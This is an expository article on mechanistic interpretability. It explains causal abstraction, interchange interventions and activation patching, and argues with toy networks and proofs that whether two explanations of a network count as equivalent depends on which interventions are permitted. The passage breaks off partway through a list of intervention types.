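# When Two Mechanistic Explanations Count as Equivalent: Dependence on the Permitted Interventions

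## Explanations of a neural network and the interventions that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but a list of several million multiplications is of little use, so they look for a shorter explanation. An explanation consists of an algorithm, or a small piece of the network, that a person can follow, together with a statement of where in the network its parts lie. Researchers test an explanation by intervening, which means changing some of the numbers inside the network while it runs, and then checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

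Often more than one explanation passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched one very small network and found more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's usual criteria, most of them incompatible with one another. The network may contain more than one mechanism, or the tests may have been too weak and a further experiment would have eliminated some of the candidates.

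In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some networks learned a known algorithm called Clock, and others learned a new one called Pizza. Small changes to the training setup could change which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, so a correct explanation of those networks includes more than one algorithm.

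Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models of the Pythia family. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that recovers most of the network's performance on a task. The task here was copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections. But connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and internal states from one kind of prompt could replace those from another. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different descriptions of the same computation. They had also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by successfully applying them to small models trained to follow two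 separate rules. They did not examine individual word positions or features inside a component, so their conclusion applies only to whole components and the connections between them.

### A network as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and their mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is the function that gives its value from the values of the variables feeding into it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats solving such a model as running the computation forward, from setting the inputs to computing whatever depends on them and continuing to the output. A neural network fits this description because its variables are the activations (the numbers its units output) and its mechanisms come from the weights. An algorithm on paper fits it too, which is why the two can be compared.

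Suppose a model has three variables. The input, A, is 0 or 1. B is the opposite of A. The output, C, is 1 if A or B is 1. On an ordinary run, C is always 1 because either A or B is 1. Fixing B at 0 is a hard intervention. It replaces B's mechanism with a constant, so that B no longer depends on A, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

| Input | Intervention | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
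| A = 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| A = 0 | B fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1 | B fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 |

No ordinary run produces the output in the third row. That output shows that C depends on B, which nobody could learn by watching inputs and outputs alone.

The same operation works on real-valued activations. For one input to a small network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a hidden unit has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Fixing that unit at 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

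### The two parts of an explanation

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into a "what" and a "where". For a vision network that recognises rectangles, the "what" might be an algorithm that detects edges, then right angles, and then checks that there are four of them. Alone, this only describes a plausible way to recognise rectangles. The "where" makes it a claim about a particular network by specifying which units detect edges and which activations count as "right angle present".

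The second part, the alignment map, is a function from network states to values of the algorithm's variables. In the simplest case, one unit stands for one yes-or-no variable, and any activation above some threshold counts as "yes". The map is less direct in a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, where a variable meaning "these two inputs are the same" has the value 1 exactly when two hidden units have equal activations. An alignment map usually discards information, and it may leave parts of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm.

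Given a map from the network to the algorithm, causal abstraction is a standard for judging whether the explanation is correct. It holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the main test, the interchange intervention, with the example of a network that adds three digits x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores that sum at some location L1, and then adds z.

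1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L1. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the activations at L1 with the recorded ones. Let the rest of the computation proceed normally.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. Its intermediate sum becomes 9, z is still 3, and the predicted output is 12.
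5. Compare. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed this one test.

An interchange intervention doesn't require writing out the alignment map beforehand, because the activations at L1 during the source run count, by stipulation, as "9". Many papers call this operation activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, although some authors use "activation patching" more loosely.

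Repeating the test over many pairs of inputs gives a score, interchange-intervention accuracy or IIA, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021):

IIA = (interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the prediction) ÷ (interchange interventions tried)

A score of 1 means every prediction was correct. If base and source are always the same input, the overwriting changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Researchers test a sample of base-source pairs because, except in tiny networks, there are too many to test them all.

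A rival explanation is that L1 holds y + z and the network adds x afterwards. On ordinary inputs, both explanations predict x + y + z. On the interchange above, the rival predicts 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12, so the test that the network has just passed doesn't distinguish the two explanations. An interchange with the source changed to (4, 5, 7) does, because the first explanation still predicts 12 while the rival predicts 13.

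The two predictions match only when the source and base differ by the same amount in the first digit as in the third. This happens in 670 of every 10,000 pairs of digit triples. So if the network keeps x + y at L1 and uses it as the first explanation describes, that explanation has an IIA of 1 and the rival has an IIA of 0.067. A researcher who happened to sample only pairs with matching differences would give both explanations an IIA of 1.

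The rival explanation also has no alignment map at L1 if L1 holds only x + y. In that case, L1's activations are identical for (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 7), but under the rival explanation they must represent 11 for the first input and 12 for the second, and no function can map the same activations to two different values.

### Ablation

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. An ablation overwrites part of the network with values meant to carry no relevant information: zeros, an average over many inputs, noise, or activations from some other input. This can show that a part matters but, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, it does not show what the part is for. The interchange on L1, by contrast, tests for a specific quantity.

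The choice of replacement value can also alter the result. In the three-variable model, fixing B at 0 changes the output when A is 0, but fixing B at 1 never changes it, so B seems to matter only under the first intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that in language models, too, a different kind of ablation may yield a different circuit for the same model and task.

### Why "the same mechanism" depends on which manipulations count

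All of these tests rest on an idea from philosophy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001), causes appear as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". To say that B causes C is to say that C would change, at least in some circumstances, if someone changed B. The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known recent version, interventionism, on which a causal explanation answers questions about what would have happened had things been different. (Woodward also sets conditions that a manipulation must meet to count as an intervention.)

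Two models differ causally only if some intervention would reveal a difference between them, so the question of whether they are the same mechanism is incomplete until we specify which interventions are allowed. The permitted set is the set of interventions over which an explanation must agree with the network. Papers also call it an intervention family or a query distribution. Two explanations are equivalent relative to a permitted set if they predict the same result for every intervention in it.

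The three-variable model is equivalent to a much simpler explanation, "C is 1, whatever A and B are", if the permitted interventions only set A. If fixing B at 0 is also permitted, the two are no longer equivalent, even though the model has not changed.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a less obvious case, with two circuits that each take four binary inputs. The first circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two results match. The second circuit also compares the first two inputs but does not use the result. It computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs and copies it to the output. The circuits give the same output on all sixteen inputs. If interventions may only fix variables at values, the circuits can be distinguished, because changing the result of the first comparison flips the first circuit's output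 but does not affect the second's.

Suppose an intervention may also replace one mechanism with another. Fixing the first comparison at "match" in the first circuit then corresponds to fixing the idle variable at "match" in the second, while rewiring the next step to compare only the last two inputs. Every intervention on the first circuit has a counterpart of this kind, and if all of them are allowed, the second circuit implements the first. Many readers will feel that it doesn't really implement it. Geiger, Harding and Icard share some of that unease, but they attribute it to intuitions about what makes a good explanation and keep the permissive definition of implementation.

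According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the formal theory of causal abstraction leaves open which interventions a test should evaluate. IIA uses one particular kind, interchange interventions, and usually weights them equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an interpretability task more generally, by a weighted set of causal questions, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. On this definition, whether the task has a unique best answer is a property of the task and the system together, "not of the network alone".

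### Rivals, and ties that last

Two different explanations can both be true of the same network. For example, "the network adds three digits" follows from "the network adds the first two digits and then the third" by leaving out the intermediate sum. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

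A network might store x + y at two locations, L1 and L2. The explanations "x + y is at L1" and "x + y is at L2" are then both true. They conflict only if each also includes the claim that the output depends on that location alone. A practical way to check whether two explanations conflict is to look for an intervention on which their predictions differ, such as overwriting L1 while leaving L2 unchanged.

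Bayat Makou and colleagues borrow the term "degeneracy" from biology for cases where several incompatible explanations fit one network equally well. The degeneracy is only apparent if some further admissible intervention would separate the explanations, and genuine if none would. After the first interchange on the adding network, the degeneracy between "x + y first" and "y + z first" was only apparent, because an interchange with the source (4, 5, 7) separated them. It is genuine for someone who can only enter digits and read the sums.

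A stronger test may reject both of the original explanations. Suppose a network copies its input A into two units, H1 and H2, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is fixed at 0, the output still always equals A, so there are two circuits, one through each unit, that each reproduce the network's behavior perfectly. This is overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the output, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the main reason why causal tests leave ties. A stronger test sets A to 1 and fixes H1 at 0 while leaving H2 alone. If the output depended only on H1, it would drop to 0. It stays at 1, so the first explanation fails, and the same test with the units swapped rejects the second. An explanation that includes both pathways passes both tests.

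## Why adding interventions can only remove explanations

One extra test ruled out both one-unit explanations of the network with redundant units, although each had reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Adding tests can rule out explanations that used to fit, but it cannot restore one that has already failed. The short proof assumes an exact fit and a fixed list of candidates, and in ordinary practice often neither condition holds.

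### Fitting a network over a permitted set

Let N be the network, Q the permitted set and E the list of candidate explanations. Leaving the network alone counts as one of the interventions in Q. N(q) stands for the network's outputs on all its inputs under the intervention q, and e(q) for the outputs that explanation e predicts under the same intervention. (Explanations with different variables need an alignment map before "the same intervention" means anything, so for now every candidate uses the network's own variables.)

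- Two explanations e and e′ are equivalent relative to Q if e(q) = e′(q) for every q in Q.
- An explanation e fits exactly over Q if e(q) = N(q) for every q in Q.
- Fit(Q) is the set of all explanations in E that fit exactly over Q.

All members of Fit(Q) are equivalent relative to Q, because each of them matches N there. They may still disagree about interventions outside Q.

Most real explanations make some mistakes, so researchers also need a way to score them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides one with its definition of an interpretability task. Write μ for the task's weighted set of causal questions, or queries, E for its admissible explanations and D for its measure of error. The score of an explanation is its average error over queries drawn from μ:

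L(e) = average of D(N(q), e(q))

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest L, apart from any symmetries the researcher has agreed to ignore. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case 1 − L where μ weights all interchange interventions equally and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The usual circuit test is another special case, with a much narrower μ that covers only the ablation of everything outside the circuit. In the paper, the choice of μ depends on the researcher's purpose.

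### The proof

Suppose Q′ contains every intervention in Q and perhaps some more. Take any explanation e in Fit(Q′). It matches N on every intervention in Q′. Since every intervention in Q is also in Q′, it matches N on all of those too, and so it belongs to Fit(Q). Therefore:

if Q ⊆ Q′, then Fit(Q′) ⊆ Fit(Q)

The same reasoning applies to pairs of explanations. If some intervention in Q separates two of them, that intervention is still there in Q′.

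Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove a version of this for activation patching. They define an experiment's "blind space" as all the differences between explanations that it cannot detect. Pooling two experiments leaves only the differences that neither can detect, so the blind space never grows. They also point out that many experiments cannot be ranked this way. If neither set of permitted interventions contains the other, each may distinguish a pair of explanations that the other cannot, even when the two sets are the same size.

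The general theory of causal models has a hierarchy of equivalences with the same structure. Two models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same data without interventions, interventionally equivalent if they also agree under interventions, and counterfactually equivalent if they agree about what would have happened in a particular case. According to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024), each equivalence is strictly stronger than the one before.

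An example in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows why the last step is strict. A patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and the two outcomes have a correlation ρ. Researchers can learn how each outcome is distributed by observing patients or assigning treatments at random, but they can't learn ρ, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. They would need ρ to infer from an untreated patient's result how that same patient would have done with treatment. In interpretability, a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with and without an intervention, so it may be possible to distinguish explanations that differ only in this way.

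### Two copies and an OR gate

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the redundant network. Its input is X, the two units that copy X are A and B, and the output is Y = A OR B. X is 1 with probability p, where 0 < p < 1.

The four candidate circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Each keeps the units it names and fixes the others at 0, so intervening on a unit outside a circuit doesn't change that circuit's prediction. For example, {A} predicts that Y equals A under any intervention on B.

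The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit predicts the wrong output.

| Intervention | Network's output | Empty circuit | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | X | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed at 0 | X | p | p | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| B fixed at 0 | X | p | 0 | p | 0 |
| B fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |

Observation alone rules out the empty circuit but doesn't distinguish between the other three. Adding only "A fixed at 0" rules out {A}, because {A} predicts an output of 0 while B keeps the real output equal to X. That leaves {B} and {A, B}. Adding only "B fixed at 0" rules out {B} instead and leaves {A} and {A, B}.

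Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that passes. Here, they would choose {B} after the first experiment and {A} after the second. Each experiment removed one wrong explanation and kept the correct one, {A, B}, but choosing the smallest circuit discards {A, B} both times.

Which explanations an intervention removes depends on the value a unit is fixed at, as well as on the unit. Fixing A at 0 removes {A}, but fixing A at 1 removes {B}, because the network then outputs 1 for every input while {B} predicts that Y will still equal X. So two researchers who both intervene only on A can find different smallest circuits, {B} if they fix it at 0 and {A} if they fix it at 1.

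Without internal interventions, we cannot use a preference for small circuits to choose between {A} and {B}, because they are the same size. Swapping the two units also leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the units alike must rank the two circuits equally.

If all five interventions are permitted and have equal weight, the average errors are:

- {A}: (0 + p + 0 + 0 + (1 − p)) ÷ 5 = 1/5 = 0.2
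- {B}: (0 + 0 + (1 − p) + p + 0) ÷ 5 = 1/5 = 0.2
- {A, B}: 0

The p cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how often X is 1. The task is now identifiable, with {A, B} as its only exact fit. Changing the weights would change the two errors of 0.2, but neither could reach 0 while every intervention has nonzero weight. Still, with an error of 0.2, {A} predicts correctly 80% of the time despite leaving out half of the mechanism, so a researcher who saw only that score might well accept {A}.

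### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about explanations that fit exactly. If none does, researchers usually keep whichever has the lowest average error, and adding interventions can enlarge the set of best explanations. With {A, B} removed from the list above and only observation and "A fixed at 0" permitted, {B} fits exactly and is the single best explanation. If "B fixed at 0" is also permitted, {A} and {B} each make an error of p on one of the three interventions, so both average p/3 and tie for best. The theorem still holds, because the set of exact fits shrinks from containing only {B} to being empty.

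Setting a threshold for the average error causes a similar problem. Suppose p is 1/2 and an explanation passes if its average error is at most 0.2. Over observation and "A fixed at 0", {A} averages (0 + 1/2) ÷ 2 = 0.25 and fails. Over all five interventions it averages 0.2 and passes, because its average error on the three added interventions is low enough to bring down the overall average. A rule that sets a maximum error for each intervention separately avoids this, since an explanation that exceeds the limit on one intervention still fails when others are added.

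The list of candidates must also stay fixed. If a researcher starts with only {A} and {B}, rejects both, and then thinks of {A, B}, the number of fitting explanations rises from zero to one. Adding candidates is legitimate, and most science proceeds this way, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the set of fitting explanations won't grow.

More seriously, the correct explanation may be missing from the list without anyone noticing. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, created this situation deliberately. Their networks were given images of three digits, and the first digit determined which of the other two the network should read. Every candidate explanation assumed that one particular unit carried the information from the first digit. In three of the networks, the information took a separate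 route and changing that unit had no effect.

The testing procedure tried only interventions on which the surviving candidates disagreed, but they all agreed about this unit and were all wrong. Their convergence on an answer was therefore no evidence that it was right. When the permitted set included interventions on the unit and the larger of two limits on intervention size applied, 97% of runs falsely certified that the survivors matched the network. Trying twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates.

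### Overdetermination in trained networks

The OR network is the simplest case of overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation associated with the philosopher David Lewis, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When X is 1, A and B are together responsible for the output, but removing only one of them would not change it. Mueller argues that interpretability methods that test for this kind of dependence will systematically miss redundant causes.

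When X is 0, however, switching on either unit changes the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalize this asymmetry to two ways of searching for circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Noising starts from a normal run and overwrites one connection at a time with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores one connection at a time. Noising can recover all the connections into an AND gate but not all those into an OR gate, and the reverse is true of denoising.

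A noising search that removes connections one by one can still find part of an OR gate. Suppose it tries A first. Removing A changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing B now changes the output, so the search keeps B and returns {B}. If it had started with B, it would have returned {A}. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that preserves a network's performance contains any one connection from each OR gate. Which one a search finds depends on the search order in one popular method and on the starting values in another.

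They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, by searching for circuits thirty times with different random seeds. Circuits found with noising alone varied more between runs than those found with both noising and denoising. Both kinds reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so the standard test did not favour the more complete circuits found with both interventions. Most of the connections into each apparent OR gate came from components with the same function, as expected if those components were interchangeable.

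Some redundancy appears only after a component is disrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes "backup heads" in language models, where a head is a component that moves information between word positions. When researchers ablate a head that normally copies the correct name into the answer, another head starts copying it, which makes the first look less important than it is. The guide suggests thinking of such pairs as OR gates. The comparison is a little loose, because A and B are both always active, whereas a backup head does little until something disrupts the main one.

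Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four language models, the researchers removed the circuit they had found and repeated the search on what was left, but recovered almost nothing. In the OR network, by contrast, removing {A} and searching again would find {B}. The result is therefore evidence against a second compact circuit of the same kind, though the paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a more diffuse backup. The check also would not detect redundancy inside the original circuit, because removing {A, B} from the OR network also leaves nothing to find.

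### Four copies and a threshold

In the OR network, changing one unit at a time was enough to reject every wrong candidate, but this will not always work. Suppose a network makes four copies of X and outputs 1 if at least two of them are on. A rival explanation has the same four copies but requires at least three to be on.

The two can disagree only when exactly two copies are on. A copy is "flipped" if an intervention sets it to the opposite of X.

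| Copies flipped | Copies on when X = 0 | Copies on when X = 1 | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | no |
| one | 1 | 3 | no |
| two | 2 | 2 | yes |

With four copies, two possible values and two inputs, there are sixteen ways to fix a single copy. The explanations agree on all sixteen, so these tests cannot distinguish a threshold of two from a threshold of three. They can rule out a threshold of one, because a single copy switched on when X is 0 would then produce an output of 1. They can also rule out a threshold of four.

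Setting two copies to 1 when X is 0 distinguishes the two explanations, because the network outputs 1 and the rival explanation predicts 0. Switching off two copies when X is 1 also works. The explanations are therefore not equivalent if the researcher may change two variables at once. If the permitted set allows only one change at a time, repeating the experiment or adding more inputs will not distinguish them.

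Allowing pairs of changes doesn't solve the problem in general either. Khanzadeh and colleagues construct two models in which the output is 1 if any of r variables is 1, or if a hidden switch is on. All r variables start at 1, and the models differ only in the hidden switch. Their outputs differ only when all r variables are set to 0 together. So for any limit on the number of simultaneous changes, there are different models that no permitted intervention can distinguish.

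Real activations are continuous, and Kadu and colleagues work out the corresponding problem for them. Let a and b be the outputs of two components, the first of which feeds into the second. Suppose that a is normally a₀, and that changing a moves b along a straight line, b = ma + c. Changing only the first component keeps the network on that line. Changing only the second leaves a at a₀. Now consider the expression:

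(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second factor is 0 in the first experiment and the first factor is 0 in the second, so the product is 0 in both. A researcher could add any multiple of the product to an explanation without changing the predictions that the experiments test. The added term affects predictions only when both components change together.

Changing one component at a time leaves a larger share of an explanation undetermined as the number of components grows. If explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, two components allow 10 adjustable coefficients. These interventions impose 7 independent constraints on the coefficients, which leaves 3 of 10 dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five components, 40 of 56 dimensions, or 71.4%, are undetermined.

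Those percentages hold for an idealised network with exactly linear connections. In 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found no difference of this type that was completely invisible under one-at-a-time changes, but the differences were often very faint under such changes. In 171 of the 185 experiments, the interaction was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when both components changed together.

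They then measured the interaction directly for one well-studied connection between two heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The one-at-a-time measurement was therefore close to right in this case, but confirming that required a joint intervention. The researchers regard this result as exploratory.

### From no internal interventions to all of them

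At one extreme, the permitted set contains no internal interventions, so a researcher can only choose inputs and read outputs. Every model with the same input-output behaviour is then equivalent. The OR network, the four-copy network, its rival and a single wire from input to output all output X, so all four are equally good explanations of one another.

If some inputs are also not permitted, the class grows further. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on digits whose colour always matched their size: large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. After up to 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to use colour, and when the researchers edited single digits so that colour and size no longer matched, the classifiers' answers departed from the shape-based rule 26% of the time.

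More data of the same kind could not have revealed this. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on a learner's worst-case error in such cases. Suppose that two models fit all the observations but disagree on a share d of the permitted interventions. A learner that only observes receives the same data whichever model is true, so it must give the same answers in both cases. Its error rates against the two models therefore add up to at least d, so it must be wrong about at least d/2 of the permitted interventions under one of the models.

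At the other extreme, the researcher may fix any set of variables at any values and read any variable afterwards. Khanzadeh and colleagues show that two models with the same variables then remain indistinguishable only if all their mechanisms give the same results in the situation under study. If some mechanism differs, its two versions disagree on some combination of inputs, and the researcher can set that combination and read the result. If the researcher can read only the final output, a few more differences go undetected, such as those in a unit that never affects the output.

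An explanation that passes such a test can be hardly any simpler than the network itself. A network with n on-off units has 3ⁿ possible hard interventions, since each unit can be left alone, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1. For a hundred units this is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the explanation must predict the result of every one. Even in the OR network, the only candidate to pass all five interventions was {A, B}, the entire network. Describing the network as copying its input through one intermediate step would require merging A and B into a single variable, and the shorter explanation would then have no intervention that corresponds to fixing A while leaving B alone. A simpler explanation is possible only if some interventions are not permitted, and those interventions might have distinguished it from its rivals.

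## How the alignment map decides which interventions are tested

Merging the OR network's two intermediate units, A and B, into a single variable M gives a shorter explanation, X → M → Y, in which M copies the input and Y copies M. The alignment map determines what fixing A at 0 means in this explanation.

Here are three possible maps.

| Value of M | Fixing only A at 0 means | Fixing only A at 1 means | Does the explanation fit? |
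|---|---|---|---|
| the value A and B share, undefined if they differ | no counterpart | no counterpart | yes |
| 1 if A or B is 1 | leaving M alone | fixing M at 1 | yes |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | fixing M at 0 | leaving M alone | no |

If M has a value only when A and B agree, fixing A alone has no counterpart in the explanation and so cannot count against it. If M is 1 whenever either unit is 1, fixing A at 0 makes M depend only on B. The explanation therefore correctly predicts that Y will equal X as usual. If M is 1 only when both units are 1, M depends only on B when A is fixed at 1. The explanation again predicts that Y will equal X, but this is wrong because the network now outputs 1 for every input.

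The network and the algorithm are the same in all three rows. The alignment map affects both whether the explanation fits and which interventions count as tests of it.

### Exact transformation

The standard definition of agreement between two causal models comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They treat the set of permitted interventions as part of the model, alongside the mechanisms and the probabilities of outside influences. One of their examples is a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Suppose someone can remove the bulbs but has no curtains, cannot reach the switch, and cannot force a bulb to stay on. The four permitted interventions are then to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both.

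To compare a detailed "low-level" model with a simpler "high-level" one, they use two maps. The map τ (tau) turns low-level states into high-level states, so it is an alignment map in the sense used so far. The map ω (omega) turns permitted low-level interventions into permitted high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every permitted low-level intervention i,

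τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

When chance plays a role, the result is a probability distribution. The map ω must also take at least one low-level intervention to each permitted high-level intervention, so that each one corresponds to something a person could do to the low-level system. It must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus some extra changes, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. Otherwise, two compatible low-level interventions could correspond to fixing one high-level variable at two different values.

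Research on cholesterol shows what happens when no exact transformation exists. Total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease, is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and trials of it contradicted one another.

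An exact fit can also depend on keeping the set of permitted interventions small. Suppose W₁ and W₂ vary independently, Z₁ copies W₁ and Z₂ copies W₂. A high-level model contains only the average of the W's and the average of the Z's, and sets the Z average equal to the W average. It fits if every permitted intervention sets both W's together or both Z's together. If we also permit fixing W₁ at 0 on its own, the average of the W's becomes half of W₂, so it still varies, but less than before. Fixing the average in the high-level model would stop it varying, and leaving it alone would let it vary as much as before, so neither corresponds to the new intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that all their examples of exact transformation would fail in this way if the permitted sets were larger.

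### Deriving the interventions from the map

Because researchers may choose ω separately from τ, they can match interventions in ways that hide a causal difference. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two models of the same two variables, where X₂ copies X₁ in one model and is independent of it in the other. The copying model permits only interventions that fix X₁, and the independent model permits only those that fix both variables at the same value. If τ leaves states unchanged and ω matches "fix X₁ at 1" with "fix both at 1", the results agree, because both variables end up at 1 either way. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

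In the most extreme case, where the only permitted intervention is doing nothing and only one set of background conditions has nonzero probability, any two models are exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a high-level model is still an exact transformation after one of its causal links is deleted. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls the definition of exact transformation "arguably too flexible" for such reasons.

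Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ by a fixed rule:

1. Take a low-level intervention and list every state compatible with it.
2. Translate each of these states with τ.
3. If the translated states are exactly those compatible with some high-level intervention, that is the counterpart.
4. If they are not, the low-level intervention has no counterpart and does not test the explanation.

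The table for the OR network follows this rule, except for a gap in its first row. Beckers and Halpern require a map to give a value for every state, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow such gaps.

Under this rule, when τ leaves states unchanged, "fix X₁ at 1" can correspond only to the same intervention in the other model, so the copying model no longer matches the independent one. Beckers and Halpern use the rule to define several relations, each stricter than the one before.

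| Relation | How ω is obtained | Demands on the permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | free choice | ω must reach every permitted high-level intervention |
| τ-abstraction | derived from τ | the modeller picks low-level interventions that have counterparts, and these determine the high-level set |
| Strong abstraction | derived from τ | it must contain every low-level intervention that has a counterpart, and the counterparts must include every possible high-level intervention |
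| Constructive abstraction | derived from τ | the same as for strong abstraction, and each high-level variable must depend on its own separate group of low-level variables |

Beckers and Halpern's relations must also hold under all background conditions, so choosing convenient probabilities can't produce a match. Strong abstraction includes every high-level hard intervention because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out, access to all of them is enough to identify an entire causal model.

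A sensible explanation can fail the strong version. Suppose the low-level model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass at 2 kg rules out no combination of energies, because velocity and height can still vary. Under the rule, fixing the mass therefore amounts to doing nothing at the high level, so the high-level model predicts no change in energy. But if the mass was 1 kg before, raising it to 2 kg doubles both energies.

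Beckers and Halpern restore a τ-abstraction by removing interventions on mass alone and keeping those that set mass, velocity and height together. They consider the result sensible and useful, and physicists would probably agree. But a researcher whose explanation of a neural network had failed could rescue the explanation in the same way, by dropping the interventions on which it failed.

Requiring coverage of every high-level intervention can also be too strong. Suppose a grid has 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and one high-level variable is the number of black pixels in the upper half while another is the number in the left half. The halves overlap in 2,500 pixels, so making all 5,000 pixels in the upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. No intervention can therefore set the first count to 5,000 and leave the second free to take any value. Strong abstraction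 fails, but a τ-abstraction holds if the permitted interventions set both counts together.

These definitions also differ in how they treat the parts of a network that an explanation ignores. In the small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, four units lie between the output and the units that represent two comparisons, and these four correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, fixing one of them counts as doing nothing to the algorithm. But setting one to a large positive value makes the network output "different" on every input, so the algorithm would fail the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard permit interventions only on groups of units that the map assigns to a variable, and under their definition the algorithm fits exactly.

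Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few minor conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. If so, researchers could always look for high-level variables in separate groups of units. Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* proposes a counterexample in which the low-level model stores several variables in a shuffled order, along with a record of that order. The high-level model restores the original order, so each of its variables depends on the record and they cannot be assigned to separate groups of units. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives strong abstractions that are not constructive.

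### Replacing mechanisms as well as fixing values

Separate groups of units are a problem for trained networks too, because one unit often contributes to several variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 if its inputs X₁ and X₂ are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes both hidden units, from 0.94 and −0.34 to 1.28 and 0.60.

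Changing the stored copy of X₂ from 0 to 1 therefore raises one unit by 0.34 and the other by 0.94. Fixing the units at 1.28 and 0.60 would make this change for the input (1, 0), but it would also set the stored copy of X₁ to 1 on every other input. An intervention that changes only the copy of X₂ has to depend on the values the units would otherwise have had.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. Suppose X is a digit and Y is "true" if X is greater than 5.

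- A hard intervention fixes a value, such as making Y always true.
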